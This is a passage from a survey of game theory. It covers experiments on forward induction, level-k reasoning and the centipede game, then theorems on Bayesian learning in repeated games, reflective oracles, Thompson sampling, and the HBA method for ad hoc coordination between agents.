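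Balkenborg and Nagel think fairness also matters. Some people would rather both players got nothing than accept 3 while the other gets 9. If more than two-ninths of second movers feel this way, playing for the 9 earns less than 7 on average, so even a first mover who understands forward induction should take the option. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt estimated the share at 40% to 70% from ultimatum games, in which one person proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If such people are common, the monetary payoffs do not represent what the players want, and the rarity of the 9–3 division is weak evidence of how they interpret surprises.

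In an experiment by Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), 230 participants played a game with an outside option that paid 7 to each player. Entry led to a game with no even split, in which the two equilibria paid 10 to one player and 5 to the other. First movers took the option 62% of the time and entered to play for the 10 only 36% of the time, but second movers conceded 78% of the time. Playing for the 10 was therefore worth 7.8 on average, slightly more than the option. Evdokimov and Rustichini also asked participants about their reasoning and found that first movers often understood that entry could be a signal but weren't confident that second movers would understand it.

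Results from games with a business setting are also mixed. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness studied a game in which firms invest in capacity and compete for a market. Incumbents tended to keep the market, contrary to what forward induction predicts, although it seemed to influence most participants.

### Level-k reasoning

People may think only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a simple belief, usually that the other player picks at random. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, a level-3 player to a level-2 player, and so on.

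In a game with several moves, Ann may see Bob do something that a player at the level she expected would never do. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, propose a rule for this, which they call strong level-k thinking. Ann assumes that Bob is at the highest level below her own that fits his moves. If no level fits, she goes back to the belief that he picks at random. In the running game, this works as follows:

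1. A level-1 Bob expects 2 from Out and 2 from In-Right, so he may choose either. A level-1 Ann expects 2 from Up and 1/2 from Down, so she plays Up.
2. A level-2 Bob expects Up and takes Out. A level-2 Ann knows that a level-1 Bob enters only to play Right, so she plays Down.
3. A level-3 Bob expects Down, so he enters and plays Right. A level-3 Ann expects Out, but if Bob enters, she concludes that he is at level 1 and plays Down.

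From level 3 onwards, the players reach the forward induction outcome. If Out pays Bob 3 instead, a level-1 Bob always takes it. A level-2 Ann who sees Bob enter therefore has no level to assign to him, so she plays Up, assuming that he picks at random. The same happens at every higher level, so Bob always stays out. Strong rationalizability, another name for extensive-form rationalizability, still predicts that he enters, as it does whenever Out pays more than 1 and less than 4. Strong level-k thinking predicts that he stays out once Out pays more than 2.

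The three outside-option experiments differ in this respect:

| Experiment | Value of the option, compared with playing for the better equilibrium against a coin-tosser | First movers who took the option | First movers who entered and played for the better equilibrium | Second movers who conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Equal | 20% | 78% | 92% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 7 compared with 5 | 62% | 36% | 78% |
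| Balkenborg and Nagel | 7 compared with 4.5 | 88% | 7% | 18% |

First movers took the option much more often when it paid more than they could expect to get, on average, by playing against someone who chose by coin toss. Level-k predicts this difference, but strong rationalizability does not. The comparison is only suggestive, because the games also differed in how fair the possible outcomes were and in how much players learned about earlier rounds.

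In Evdokimov and Rustichini's experiment, strong level-k thinking fits 62% of first movers' choices but 22% of second movers', while strong rationalizability fits 36% of first movers' choices and 78% of second movers'. Schipper and Zhou suggest that it is natural for first movers to assume the other player moves at random, since they have not yet seen that player do anything, but less natural for second movers, who have already seen a move.

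Evdokimov and Rustichini report a similar pattern in the Bonn data, where they say only 43% of second movers chose the even split. But Balkenborg and Nagel report 43% for first movers and 82% for second movers. With the correct figure, strong level-k thinking fits both roles well in Bonn, so the difference between roles appears only in Evdokimov and Rustichini's own data.

Players can also reach the forward induction outcome without inferring anything from Bob's entry. Suppose Out gives Bob 3, and Ann ignores that he gave this up to enter. A level-1 Bob would play Right if he were in the game, because he thinks Ann picks at random and Right could give him 4 instead of 1. A level-2 Ann expects this and plays Down, and a level-3 Bob expects Down and enters. Schipper and Zhou call this backward level-k thinking.

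### Burning money

The theory of burning money requires the second mover to treat burning as a signal, and then to treat not burning as a signal too. If people take only the first step, the first mover should benefit from burning money but not from merely having the option to burn it.

Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that the first mover had an advantage when the moves came one after another, but not when subjects saw the game as a single table of strategies and payoffs. Even with sequential moves, subjects burned money only about 6% of the time. The advantage also appeared in a control treatment where the first mover chose between two identical games. Since this choice could not reveal anything about the first mover's plans, moving first seems to have been enough to create the advantage.

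A later experiment with 96 students in Wrocław separated the two effects. Two players each chose a large or a small set of shapes, and each shape was worth a point. They did best by choosing different sets, but both wanted the large one. Before they chose, the first mover could give up one point. In one version of the game, a first mover who kept the point was sure of at least 3. One who gave it up could get more than 3 only by taking the large set while the other player took the small one. In the control treatment, first movers pressed one of two keys without knowing which would lose them the point, so the other player could learn nothing about their intentions from the loss.

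First movers burned the point in 37.5% of rounds when they could do so deliberately. Those who burned it were more likely to choose the large set, and second movers were more likely to leave it to them. Both effects were much weaker in the control treatment. Second movers could tell whether the point had been burned only by looking at the game the first mover had not chosen. An eye-tracker at one terminal in each session showed that they looked 62.5% of the time when the choice was deliberate and 14.1% of the time when it was not. These results are good evidence that people read a deliberate sacrifice as a signal, at least after practice and with a simple display.

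The evidence for the second step is much weaker. When first movers deliberately kept the point, they got their worst outcome, taking the small set while the other player took the large one, 50% of the time, compared with 41% in practice rounds where nobody could burn anything. Second movers may have taken the decision not to burn as a sign of weakness, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the practice rounds always came first.

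### An opponent that never slips

In all these experiments, a second mover could suspect that an entry was a mistake. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) largely removed this possibility by having 50 students in Groningen play against a computer. They told the students that the computer did not learn from earlier games and always played the best response to a plan it attributed to them. The students therefore had reason to treat a surprising move as part of a plan, even if the computer had predicted their play wrongly.

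One of the games was Reny's, with the computer moving first. If the computer gives up 3 by continuing, the participant should stop according to backward induction but continue according to forward induction. In a second game, the researchers swapped the computer's payoffs from stopping at its first and second moves, so it gave up 2 by continuing at the start and could take 3 later. The participant should then stop under both kinds of reasoning.

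Participants continued more often in Reny's game than in the second game, as forward induction predicts, and 42 of the 50 continued at least as often in Reny's game. The researchers also used a shortened version of Reny's game that began with the participant's move. The computer had not given anything up in this version, so forward induction predicts that the participant will stop. But only 6 participants continued more often in the full game than in the shortened one, while 24 did the reverse. Another pair of games gave a similar result.

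Ghosh and colleagues suggest that many participants looked only at what the computer would do next. They may have expected it to gamble in Reny's game, where it would choose between a sure 2 and a chance of 4, and to stop in the second game, where it could take a sure 3. One participant wrote that the computer would average the possible payoffs of 4 and 1 and compare the result with 2. This rule explains the difference between the two full games without referring to the computer's first move. The shortened games are therefore the better test of forward induction, and they give it little support.

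### The centipede game

In the centipede game, both backward and forward induction imply that the first player should stop at once. Experiments on the game therefore cannot distinguish between them, but they can test whether either describes what people do. In the first well-known experiment, by McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), players stopped at the first move in only 37 of 662 games, and their behaviour did not converge to the backward induction outcome as they gained experience.

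McKelvey and Palfrey explained this with a mixed population like those in reputation models. About 5% of players in their model are altruists who continue, and selfish players imitate them for the first few moves. The model's predictions depend heavily on how many altruists players believe there are.

Another explanation is that players make mistakes. Fey and colleagues (1996) tested a version of the centipede game in which the total payoff stayed the same throughout, so continuing could not benefit both players. Of the alternatives to Nash equilibrium they compared, quantal response equilibrium fitted best. In this model, players make errors, but make costly ones less often, and expect others to do the same.

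Two groups of researchers looked for players who reliably reason backwards. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) recruited chess players, and every grandmaster in their experiment stopped at the first opportunity. Players with lower chess ratings were more likely to continue. When Levitt, List and Sadoff tried to replicate the result, none of their 16 grandmasters stopped at the first move.

Skill at chess does not determine what a player expects the opponent to do. Even a grandmaster who has worked out the whole game can gain by continuing if they expect the opponent to continue. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, objects that researchers cannot verify that chess players have common knowledge of one another's rationality, or that ordinary subjects lack it. The players in the two chess experiments may therefore have been equally capable but had different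 expectations about their opponents.

Information can also change expectations. Maniadis (2010) found that telling subjects how others had played moved them strongly towards the backward induction outcome. When he added uncertainty about payoffs, the same kind of information had the opposite effect. This is hard to explain if people continue only because they cannot work backwards.

### Asking players what they believe

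Wang measured beliefs directly. In his experiment, 120 students in Pittsburgh played 15 rounds of a three-move centipede game with these payoffs, or a version in which the total was always 50:

| How play ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 20 | 10 |
| First player continues, second player stops | 10 | 40 |
| Both continue, first player stops | 40 | 30 |
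| Nobody stops | 25 | 45 |

In both versions, the first player should continue at the start if the second player has more than a 1/3 chance of continuing. The second player should continue if the first player has more than a 2/3 chance of continuing again. Wang chose the payoffs in the constant-total version to keep these thresholds the same, so players who care only about their own money and have the same beliefs in both versions should play them the same way.

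Players began by choosing their moves for the whole game. First players then predicted whether the second player would continue. Second players gave probabilities for each combination of the first player's plan and prediction, and gave new ones if they learned that the first player had continued. Wang paid both players for accuracy, so he could check whether their choices were best replies to their stated beliefs and how those beliefs changed after the first move.

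Choices often matched stated beliefs. The rate of matching was below 100% in both versions, though not significantly below 80%, and it was higher when the total stayed constant. In that version, second players also became more likely over time to begin with full confidence in the first player's rationality, but there was no such trend when the total could grow.

Forward induction requires a second player who sees the first player continue to be certain that the first player planned to stop at the last move and continued because they expected the second player to continue. Very few second players were this certain in either version, and possibly fewer when the total stayed constant, although the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.09). Wang's test is strict, because a second player who was 95% sure is classed as not believing it. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people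 routinely keep full confidence in another player's rationality for as long as they can.

Wang's explanation is that some players care about the total payoff as well as their own. Such players gain by continuing when the total grows, and others who know this can rationally continue too. Consistent with this, both players continued more often in the version where the total grew. A second player who thinks the first may value the total could read continuing as evidence that the first does, rather than as a slip or a bid for a larger share.

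## Whether Bayesian learners reach equilibrium, and which one

In the Bonn experiment, each side's usual choice was a good response to the other's, whether or not the players had thought about one another's rationality. Perhaps players in general need no common belief in rationality, because they learn what the others do from repeated play. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) is the best-known version of this idea.

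In their model, the same players repeat the same game forever and see every past move. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using for the whole repeated game. They update this prior by Bayes' rule and choose whatever maximises their discounted payoff. They don't have to know the other players' payoffs or believe that the other players are rational.

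### The grain-of-truth theorem

The theorem has four steps:

1. Each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.
2. As the players update, their forecasts of one another's next moves become accurate along the path that play actually takes.
3. Each player's strategy is a best response to these forecasts.
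4. For any small number ε, there comes a time after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

A simple case shows why forecasts improve. Suppose Bob's strategy doesn't randomise, and Ann initially gives it a probability of 1/1000. Each time Bob moves, Bayes' rule divides her probability for his true strategy by the probability she had given to that move. Her probability for the true strategy never falls, because that strategy gives each of his moves probability 1. It more than doubles whenever he surprises her with a move she had given less than 1/2. Ten such surprises would push it above 1, so there can be at most nine, however long the game lasts.

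Ann may still not know which strategy Bob is using, since many strategies can produce the same moves. This complicates the last step, because her choices also depend on what she thinks Bob would do if she deviated, and she could be wrong about that. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) describes a solution that replaces Bob's real response to a deviation by Ann with the response she expects, and does the same for her responses to him. These changes don't affect the moves they actually make, and they make each strategy a best response to the other. The players' real strategies therefore produce the same moves as an equilibrium, even if they don't form one themselves.

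For example, Ann and Bob might cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to retaliate permanently after any defection. But Bob would retaliate only after two defections in a row. If Ann knew this, she could defect every other round and average a payoff of 4 instead of 3. They still play as they would in the equilibrium with permanent retaliation.

The theorem also depends on the game having no end. Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* shows that when the game is long but finite, the same condition does not imply approximate Nash play.

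### Two learners in the prisoner's dilemma

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the theorem with an example from Kalai and Lehrer. Each player thinks the other is using one of a list of plans. Every plan on the list cooperates until a set number of rounds has passed or the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for good. The number of rounds can be zero, so that the player always defects, or infinite, so that the player defects only once the other has.

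A player's best response to any prior over this list is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That strategy is also on the list. So if both players' priors give every strategy on the list positive probability, each prior contains a grain of truth, and play ends in either permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

The choice between them depends on how likely each player thinks the other is to retaliate permanently. Take the report's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose Ann gives probability w to permanent retaliation and the rest to constant defection. She expects 30w + 9(1 − w) if she cooperates until Bob defects, and 14w + 10(1 − w) if she always defects. Cooperating is at least as good when w is at least 1/17, or about 6%. The same calculation applies to Bob.

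| Ann's probability for retaliation | Bob's probability for retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Both cooperate for ever |
| 5% | 5% | Both defect for ever |
| 10% | 5% | Ann cooperates once, then both defect for ever |

In all three cases, both players are rational and both priors contain a grain of truth, so the theorem guarantees that play converges to an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors, so learning alone doesn't explain the choice of equilibrium.

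More accurate beliefs may also come too late to help. In the third case, Bob sees Ann cooperate in the first round and becomes certain that she is a permanent retaliator. He now knows that cooperating from the start would have given him 30 instead of the 14 he gets by defecting. But Ann will defect from now on whatever he does, so his best response is to keep defecting.

Sometimes a player never learns which strategy her opponent is following. Suppose Bob is a permanent retaliator, but Ann is 95% sure that he will cooperate for exactly 50 rounds and gives only a 5% chance to permanent retaliation. She does best to defect in round 50, one round before she expects him to. From round 51 on, Bob defects under either plan, so she can't learn from his moves which one he is following.

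This example works only because the list is so restricted. Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat breaks the grain of truth. A player who thinks the opponent may be using tit-for-tat can have reason to cooperate again after a defection, to try to restore cooperation. No plan on the list does this, and tit-for-tat may not be the best response either. The list would have to include the new best responses, and then the best responses to those.

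### Why open-minded priors can fail

Players' beliefs are sure to contain a grain of truth if each player already knows the other's strategy and the two strategies form an equilibrium. But this assumes the coordination that learning was supposed to produce. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asks whether players could start with broad priors that do not assume that coordination.

Suppose Ann and Bob each repeatedly choose heads or tails, and each is certain that the other chooses heads with a fixed but unknown probability. A player who was right about this could learn the other's probability from past rounds. But both players change their choices as they learn, so both are wrong, and each in effect takes the other to be less sophisticated than themselves.

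Nachbar proves that this problem is general. In a large class of games, no beliefs can satisfy all of these requirements:

- **Learnability:** If the players use any of the strategies they consider possible for each other, their forecasts become accurate in almost every round.
- **Diversity:** A player who considers a strategy possible also allows for simple variations on it, such as the same rule with the actions relabelled, and both players consider similar strategies.
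- **Consistency:** Each player has an approximately optimal strategy among those the other considers possible.

The proof pairs each strategy with what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, Ann gets 1 if the two coins match, and Bob gets 1 if they differ. If Ann's plan does not randomise, its evil twin is a plan for Bob that always chooses the side opposite Ann's. Ann then gets 0 in every round, though she could average 1/2 by tossing her coin.

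If Bob considers Ann's plan possible, diversity requires her to consider its evil twin possible, because the twin is her own plan with the sides swapped. Learnability then requires that she would learn to predict the twin if Bob used it, and she would see that her plan was bad. Her plan is therefore not a good response to her own beliefs. The same is true of every plan Bob considers possible, so he has ruled out any plan that is best for her.

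Randomising does not avoid this problem. If a randomising plan is approximately optimal, so is some plan that always picks one of the actions the randomising plan makes reasonably likely, and that second plan has an evil twin. Nachbar's 1997 result left open whether players could avoid the problem by both randomising and settling for approximately optimal play, and the later paper shows that they cannot. In an earlier working paper, Nachbar describes the difficulty as a potential conflict between prediction and optimisation.

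More powerful players face the same problem. The set of strategies that depend on only a fixed number of past rounds satisfies the diversity requirement, and so does the set of strategies that a computer program can carry out. In either case, a player who could learn every strategy in the set would have to use one outside it.

For players with any degree of patience, the theorem covers games in which no fixed action guarantees a player as much as they can always get by responding optimally to the opponent's strategy. The game after Bob's entry is one of these, because either of Ann's actions could give her 0, but she can always get at least 4/5 by responding optimally. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting there guarantees a player 1, and the opponent can hold them to 1 even if they respond optimally, which is why the list of retaliation plans could work in that game.

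Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) presents very simple games in which players who are unsure of one another's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. In matching pennies, a rational player is willing to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If chance slightly alters the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero, so the players do not randomise. A player who could predict the other would then exploit them, but they cannot both do so.

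### Learning only what optimal players do

Norman argues that Nachbar requires players to learn more than they need to reach equilibrium. Suppose Ann always plays Up after Bob enters. The evil twin of her strategy is a strategy for Bob that always plays Right, which gives both of them 0. Once a rational Bob has learned to predict Up, he would not keep playing Right, because Left would be better for him. Ann can therefore reach equilibrium without being able to learn the evil twin's pattern.

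Norman therefore requires players to learn only the path that their own approximately optimal strategies produce. If they can learn it and they consider those strategies possible, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. Under this requirement, the only opponent who poses a problem is what Norman calls an "evil genius", who hurts the other player while also responding optimally. An example is an opponent in matching pennies who always chooses the opposite side from the other player.

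To identify the games where the impossibility result still applies, Norman calculates what a player can get from a fixed action if the opponent chooses, among their own best responses, the one that is worst for the player. In the game after entry, Bob's best response to Up is Left, which gives Ann 4. This is more than the 4/5 she can secure by responding optimally to him, so the impossibility result does not apply. In matching pennies, Bob's best response to either side gives Ann 0, less than the 1/2 she can secure. The result therefore still applies to matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, at least when players are sufficiently impatient. Equilibria in which players always randomise among all their actions remain a problem however patient the players are.

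Outside this class, Norman gives examples of successful learning. In one, two players in a coordination game need to choose the same action. Each knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a fixed number of recent rounds, and starts with a uniform prior over all such strategies. If the limit on memory is high enough, they can randomise until they happen to match and then keep matching. They must know the limit, because otherwise a strategy that had long been predictable could still produce new behaviour. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends this line of work to language models, assuming a grain of truth and a game outside the class where learning fails.

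Norman takes the other example from Alvaro Sandroni. Two players play a coordination game with one outcome that is best for both, and each believes that the other strictly reciprocates. With suitable discount factors, always cooperating is then optimal, and both become confident that the other will cooperate too. They reach the best equilibrium because their initial beliefs favoured it. Norman's theorem shows that rational players can learn to coordinate, but it does not determine which equilibrium they will reach from other priors.

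### Reflective oracles

A general solution would need a large set of strategies that includes the best responses of learners who consider every strategy in it possible. Players can't always predict one another by simulation, because if Ann's program runs Bob's and Bob's runs Ann's, neither ever finishes.

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to avoid this. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle themselves. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It also determines what counts as the output of a program that never finishes.

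Allowing the oracle to randomise prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, which makes the program output 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, where the rules allow a random answer.

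The set of strategies consists of everything that such programs can play with the oracle's help. It contains its own Bayesian learners for three reasons:

1. The programs can be listed one after another, so a prior can give each strategy in the set a positive probability.
2. A program with access to the oracle can calculate what this prior predicts.
3. Such a program can also choose the best action. To compare two actions, it describes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better, and asks the oracle about it. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer, and both are optimal.

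Ann's prior therefore gives positive probability to Bob's strategy even if Bob is a Bayesian learner with a similar prior about her. The third step also explains how such players can reach equilibria that require randomising. In matching pennies, Ann has no reason of her own to randomise when heads and tails are equally good, but the oracle answers her question at random, and that answer determines her choice.

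Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the set fails its diversity condition. For every randomising strategy, the set must contain a strategy that never randomises and always picks an action the first one makes reasonably likely. But the set includes a strategy that determines in each round what the next program on the list would do, and does the opposite. Every program that never randomises therefore eventually picks an action that this strategy would not. Foster and Young's argument also fails, because the oracle can influence the players' expected payoffs enough to create exact ties, which their argument rules out.

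Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that if Bayesian players know the repeated game and have suitable priors over this set of strategies, their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. The paper also extends the construction to more than two actions and applies it to agents that are uncertain about their own future choices.

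### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

Players may also have to learn the rules and payoffs as they go. In that case, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that Bayesian players reach equilibrium, because they may think it too dangerous to experiment.

Leike and colleagues show this with two agents who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could win two-thirds of them by always playing tails. But each agent's prior gives a very high probability to never being rewarded again if it departs from its routine. Neither agent therefore tries anything else and discovers the mistake, even though both priors give some probability to the truth.

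Thompson sampling makes agents experiment. An agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and behaves optimally for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again. The period between draws must be long enough to cover most of the future rewards the agent cares about. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the first 44 rounds account for 99% of the total weight on rewards.

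Suppose that Ann and Bob repeat the running game, and Bob thinks that she either always plays Up or always plays Down after he enters. In fact she always plays Down. If he gives Down probability p, entering once and playing Right is worth trying when

p > (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

At a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If Bob gives Down only 5%, he takes Out in every round, gets 2 each time and never learns that he could have had 4, even though his prior contains a grain of truth. Under Thompson sampling, he has a 5% chance of drawing the true hypothesis each time he samples, so he will eventually enter and find out.

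Leike and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling over a suitable class of environments converge to equilibrium in any unknown game that a computer could run. For any ε, the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The agents don't need to know at first that other agents exist. Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller version of the proof.

Experimenting can still lead to a worse equilibrium. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bob cooperates until Ann defects and then defects for ever. Ann gives this strategy a probability of 90% and constant defection 10%. If she maximised her expected payoff, she would cooperate. Under Thompson sampling, she has a 10% chance of starting with the wrong hypothesis and defecting, which triggers Bob's permanent retaliation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem still holds.

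These results are far from a practical algorithm. The strategies are only limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answer but cannot determine when they are close enough. Leike and colleagues' procedure approximates the oracle by answering a growing list of questions with increasing precision. It runs each program for a limited number of steps, checks whether the answers are consistent, and revises earlier ones if they are not. The theorems give no bound on how long any of this would take.

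The players also have to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in the real world, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Reflective oracles can differ in how they answer borderline questions, so sharing one gives the players some coordination before the game begins, much as a shared convention does. *Fixed points in mortal population games* describes another proposal, which is to give up complete models of the other players. Under infra-Bayesianism, an agent can use models that predict some parts of its environment and leave the rest open.

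### What repeated play does not teach

All these learners improve their predictions only where they get evidence. Leike and colleagues note that agents in an unknown game generally do not learn to predict what would happen in histories they never see, and may respond badly if one occurs. They contrast these agents with ones that know the game and one another's strategies, for whom a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

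Some theorists build this limit into their definition of equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players respond optimally to their beliefs and see nothing that contradicts them, but may be wrong about what they do not see. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) describes this as a stable point that earlier learning could have produced, and requires players to be rational only along the path of play. For example, Bob might take Out for ever because he wrongly expects Ann to play Up. An observer would see the same moves in the equilibrium where Ann really would play Up.

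Ann's beliefs about Bob have the same gap. Suppose Bob takes Out for a thousand rounds and then enters. Before the first round, Ann thought he was very unlikely to enter for the first time in round 1001, but that if he did, the odds of Left to Right were 3 to 2. The two strategies both prescribe Out in each of the first thousand rounds, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same amount each round, and the ratio stays the same. When Bob enters, Ann gives Left a probability of 0.6, as her prior implied.

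Experience could help Ann if her prior connected Bob's entry with something she had already seen, such as what other players did after entering. Knowing how Bob learns could also help. If he uses Thompson sampling and thinks that Ann always plays either Up or Down, he enters only when he draws the hypothesis that she plays Down, so she should expect Right. If he enters because of an occasional random error, she has no such reason to expect Right. A thousand rounds of Out fit both explanations equally well, so Ann still has to rely on her prior to decide between them.

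## Programs that choose among a fixed list of types

The learners in the previous section need priors over an enormous set of strategies, and the theorems about them put no limit on how long learning takes. Someone building a working agent can instead start with a short list of ways the other player might behave. AI researchers often take this approach to ad hoc coordination, the problem of working with unfamiliar agents without prior agreement.

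### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) proposed a general method, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), that combines Harsanyi's types with Richard Bellman's equation for planning several steps ahead.

1. The designer supplies a list of behavioural types. Each is a program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each of the other player's possible next moves. An expert can write the types by hand, or software can generate them from the game's rules or from records of past play.
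2. The agent starts with a prior probability for each type.
3. After each move by the other player, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. For each of its own possible actions, the agent calculates an expected payoff over the ways play could continue, weighted by its beliefs and by the types' predictions.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff, then returns to step 3.

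Write H for the history so far, Pr(θ | H) for the current probability of type θ, and π(b | H, θ) for the probability that this type plays b next. If every round is the same game, the value of an action a is

E(a | H) = Σ Pr(θ | H) × π(b | H, θ) × [u(a, b) + γ × max E(a′ | H, a, b)],

where the sum covers every type θ and every move b, u is the agent's payoff, γ is its discount factor, and the maximum is over its next action a′. The calculation already includes the value of experimenting, since an action that would reveal the other player's type leads to better choices later. Its cost grows exponentially with the number of rounds considered, so in practice the agent looks only a few rounds ahead or samples some of the possible continuations.

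HBA treats equilibrium selection as a forecasting problem instead of aiming for an equilibrium, for three reasons. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that a game may have several equilibria, some worse than others, and that equilibrium concepts assume a degree of rationality that strangers may not have. The designer also controls only one of the players.

### Updating after a defection

Suppose Ann uses HBA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two types on her list. The reciprocator plays tit-for-tat but defects by accident 5% of the time when tit-for-tat calls for cooperation. The defector defects 95% of the time. Ann's prior is 90% for the reciprocator and 10% for the defector. She cooperates in the first round, and Bob defects.

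| Type | Prior | Probability of defecting | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 32% |
| Defector | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 68% |

If Ann cooperates again and Bob defects again, the probability that Bob is the defector type rises to 98%. If he cooperates instead, it returns to exactly 10%, because each defection multiplies the odds that he is the defector type by 19 and each cooperative move divides them by 19.

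These figures apply only while Ann keeps cooperating. Once she defects, a reciprocator retaliates in the next round. If it does so 95% of the time, it defects as often as the defector does, and Ann learns nothing about Bob's type from that move.

The result also depends on how often Ann thinks a reciprocator slips:

| Assumed slip rate | Probability of the defector after one defection | After two |
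|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 68% | 98% |
| 10% | 51% | 91% |
| 20% | 35% | 71% |

To see what Ann should do next, take the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. For simplicity, suppose she plans as if there will be no more slips and a defector will always defect. Let d be her current probability that Bob is a defector.

As with the retaliation plans in the previous section, cooperating is worth 30 if Bob is a reciprocator and 9 if he is a defector, so its expected value is 30(1 − d) + 9d.

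If she defects against a reciprocator, she gets 5 now. She then does best to cooperate while he retaliates once, after which both can cooperate again. The whole plan is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Defecting against a defector is worth 10. The expected value of defecting is therefore 29.3(1 − d) + 10d, so cooperating is better when d is below 7/17, or about 41%.

Ann cooperates after Bob's first defection if the assumed slip rate is 20%, but defects if it is 10%. Her response switches at about 15%, although Bob's move and all the payoffs stay the same. Listing reciprocators with several slip rates would not remove this dependence, because her response to the first defection would then depend on their average slip rate under her prior.

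An agent's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent that looked only one round ahead would defect whatever it believed about Bob, because defection gives a higher payoff in that round against either type.

### When beliefs about types become accurate

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines when this kind of updating works and extends the grain-of-truth theorem to games whose circumstances change during play. If the other player keeps one type throughout, and the list includes that type with a positive prior, the agent's forecasts become accurate. As before, the agent may never learn which type it faces, because several types can predict the same moves.

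Updating works less well if Bob can change type. Suppose he cooperates ten times in Ann's prisoner's dilemma and then becomes a defector, while she keeps cooperating. His first ten defections only return her belief that he is a defector to its initial 10%, and the eleventh raises it to 68%.

Bayes' rule can fail completely if the types never make mistakes. Albrecht and colleagues describe a player who is randomly assigned one of two types in each round, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once the player has played both A and B, neither type fits the history, so both have probability zero and the rule can't be applied.

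One remedy is to add the probabilities that each type gave to the observed moves instead of multiplying them. In that example, the agent then learns the correct 50–50 split. But adding causes a different error when Bob always plays A and the list contains one type that always plays A and another that tosses a coin between A and B. However long the game lasts, the agent gives the first type a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3, whereas multiplying would lead it to certainty about the first.

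Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding works if, on average, the types eventually stop choosing the same moves and stop randomising. Ann's two types meet neither condition, since each sometimes makes the other's usual move. The proof therefore does not cover a player who must tell an accidental defection from a change of type.

With several other players, the agent may also need to track combinations of types. If two players each have one of two types, but never the same one, an agent that updates its beliefs about each player separately can end up giving a quarter of the probability to each combination, including the two that never occur. Keeping a probability for every combination avoids this error, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

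Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used another remedy, reweighting evidence by when it was observed so that the agent can quickly recognise a change of type. They tested HBA at a public science exhibition, where visitors played repeated prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors against it or against other algorithms. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA won significantly more often than the visitors and an alternative algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, it influenced what people believed about it, so that both players ended up cooperating.

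However, an agent that gives more weight to recent moves will also react more strongly to a single slip, even after a long record of cooperation.

### How the prior affects payoffs

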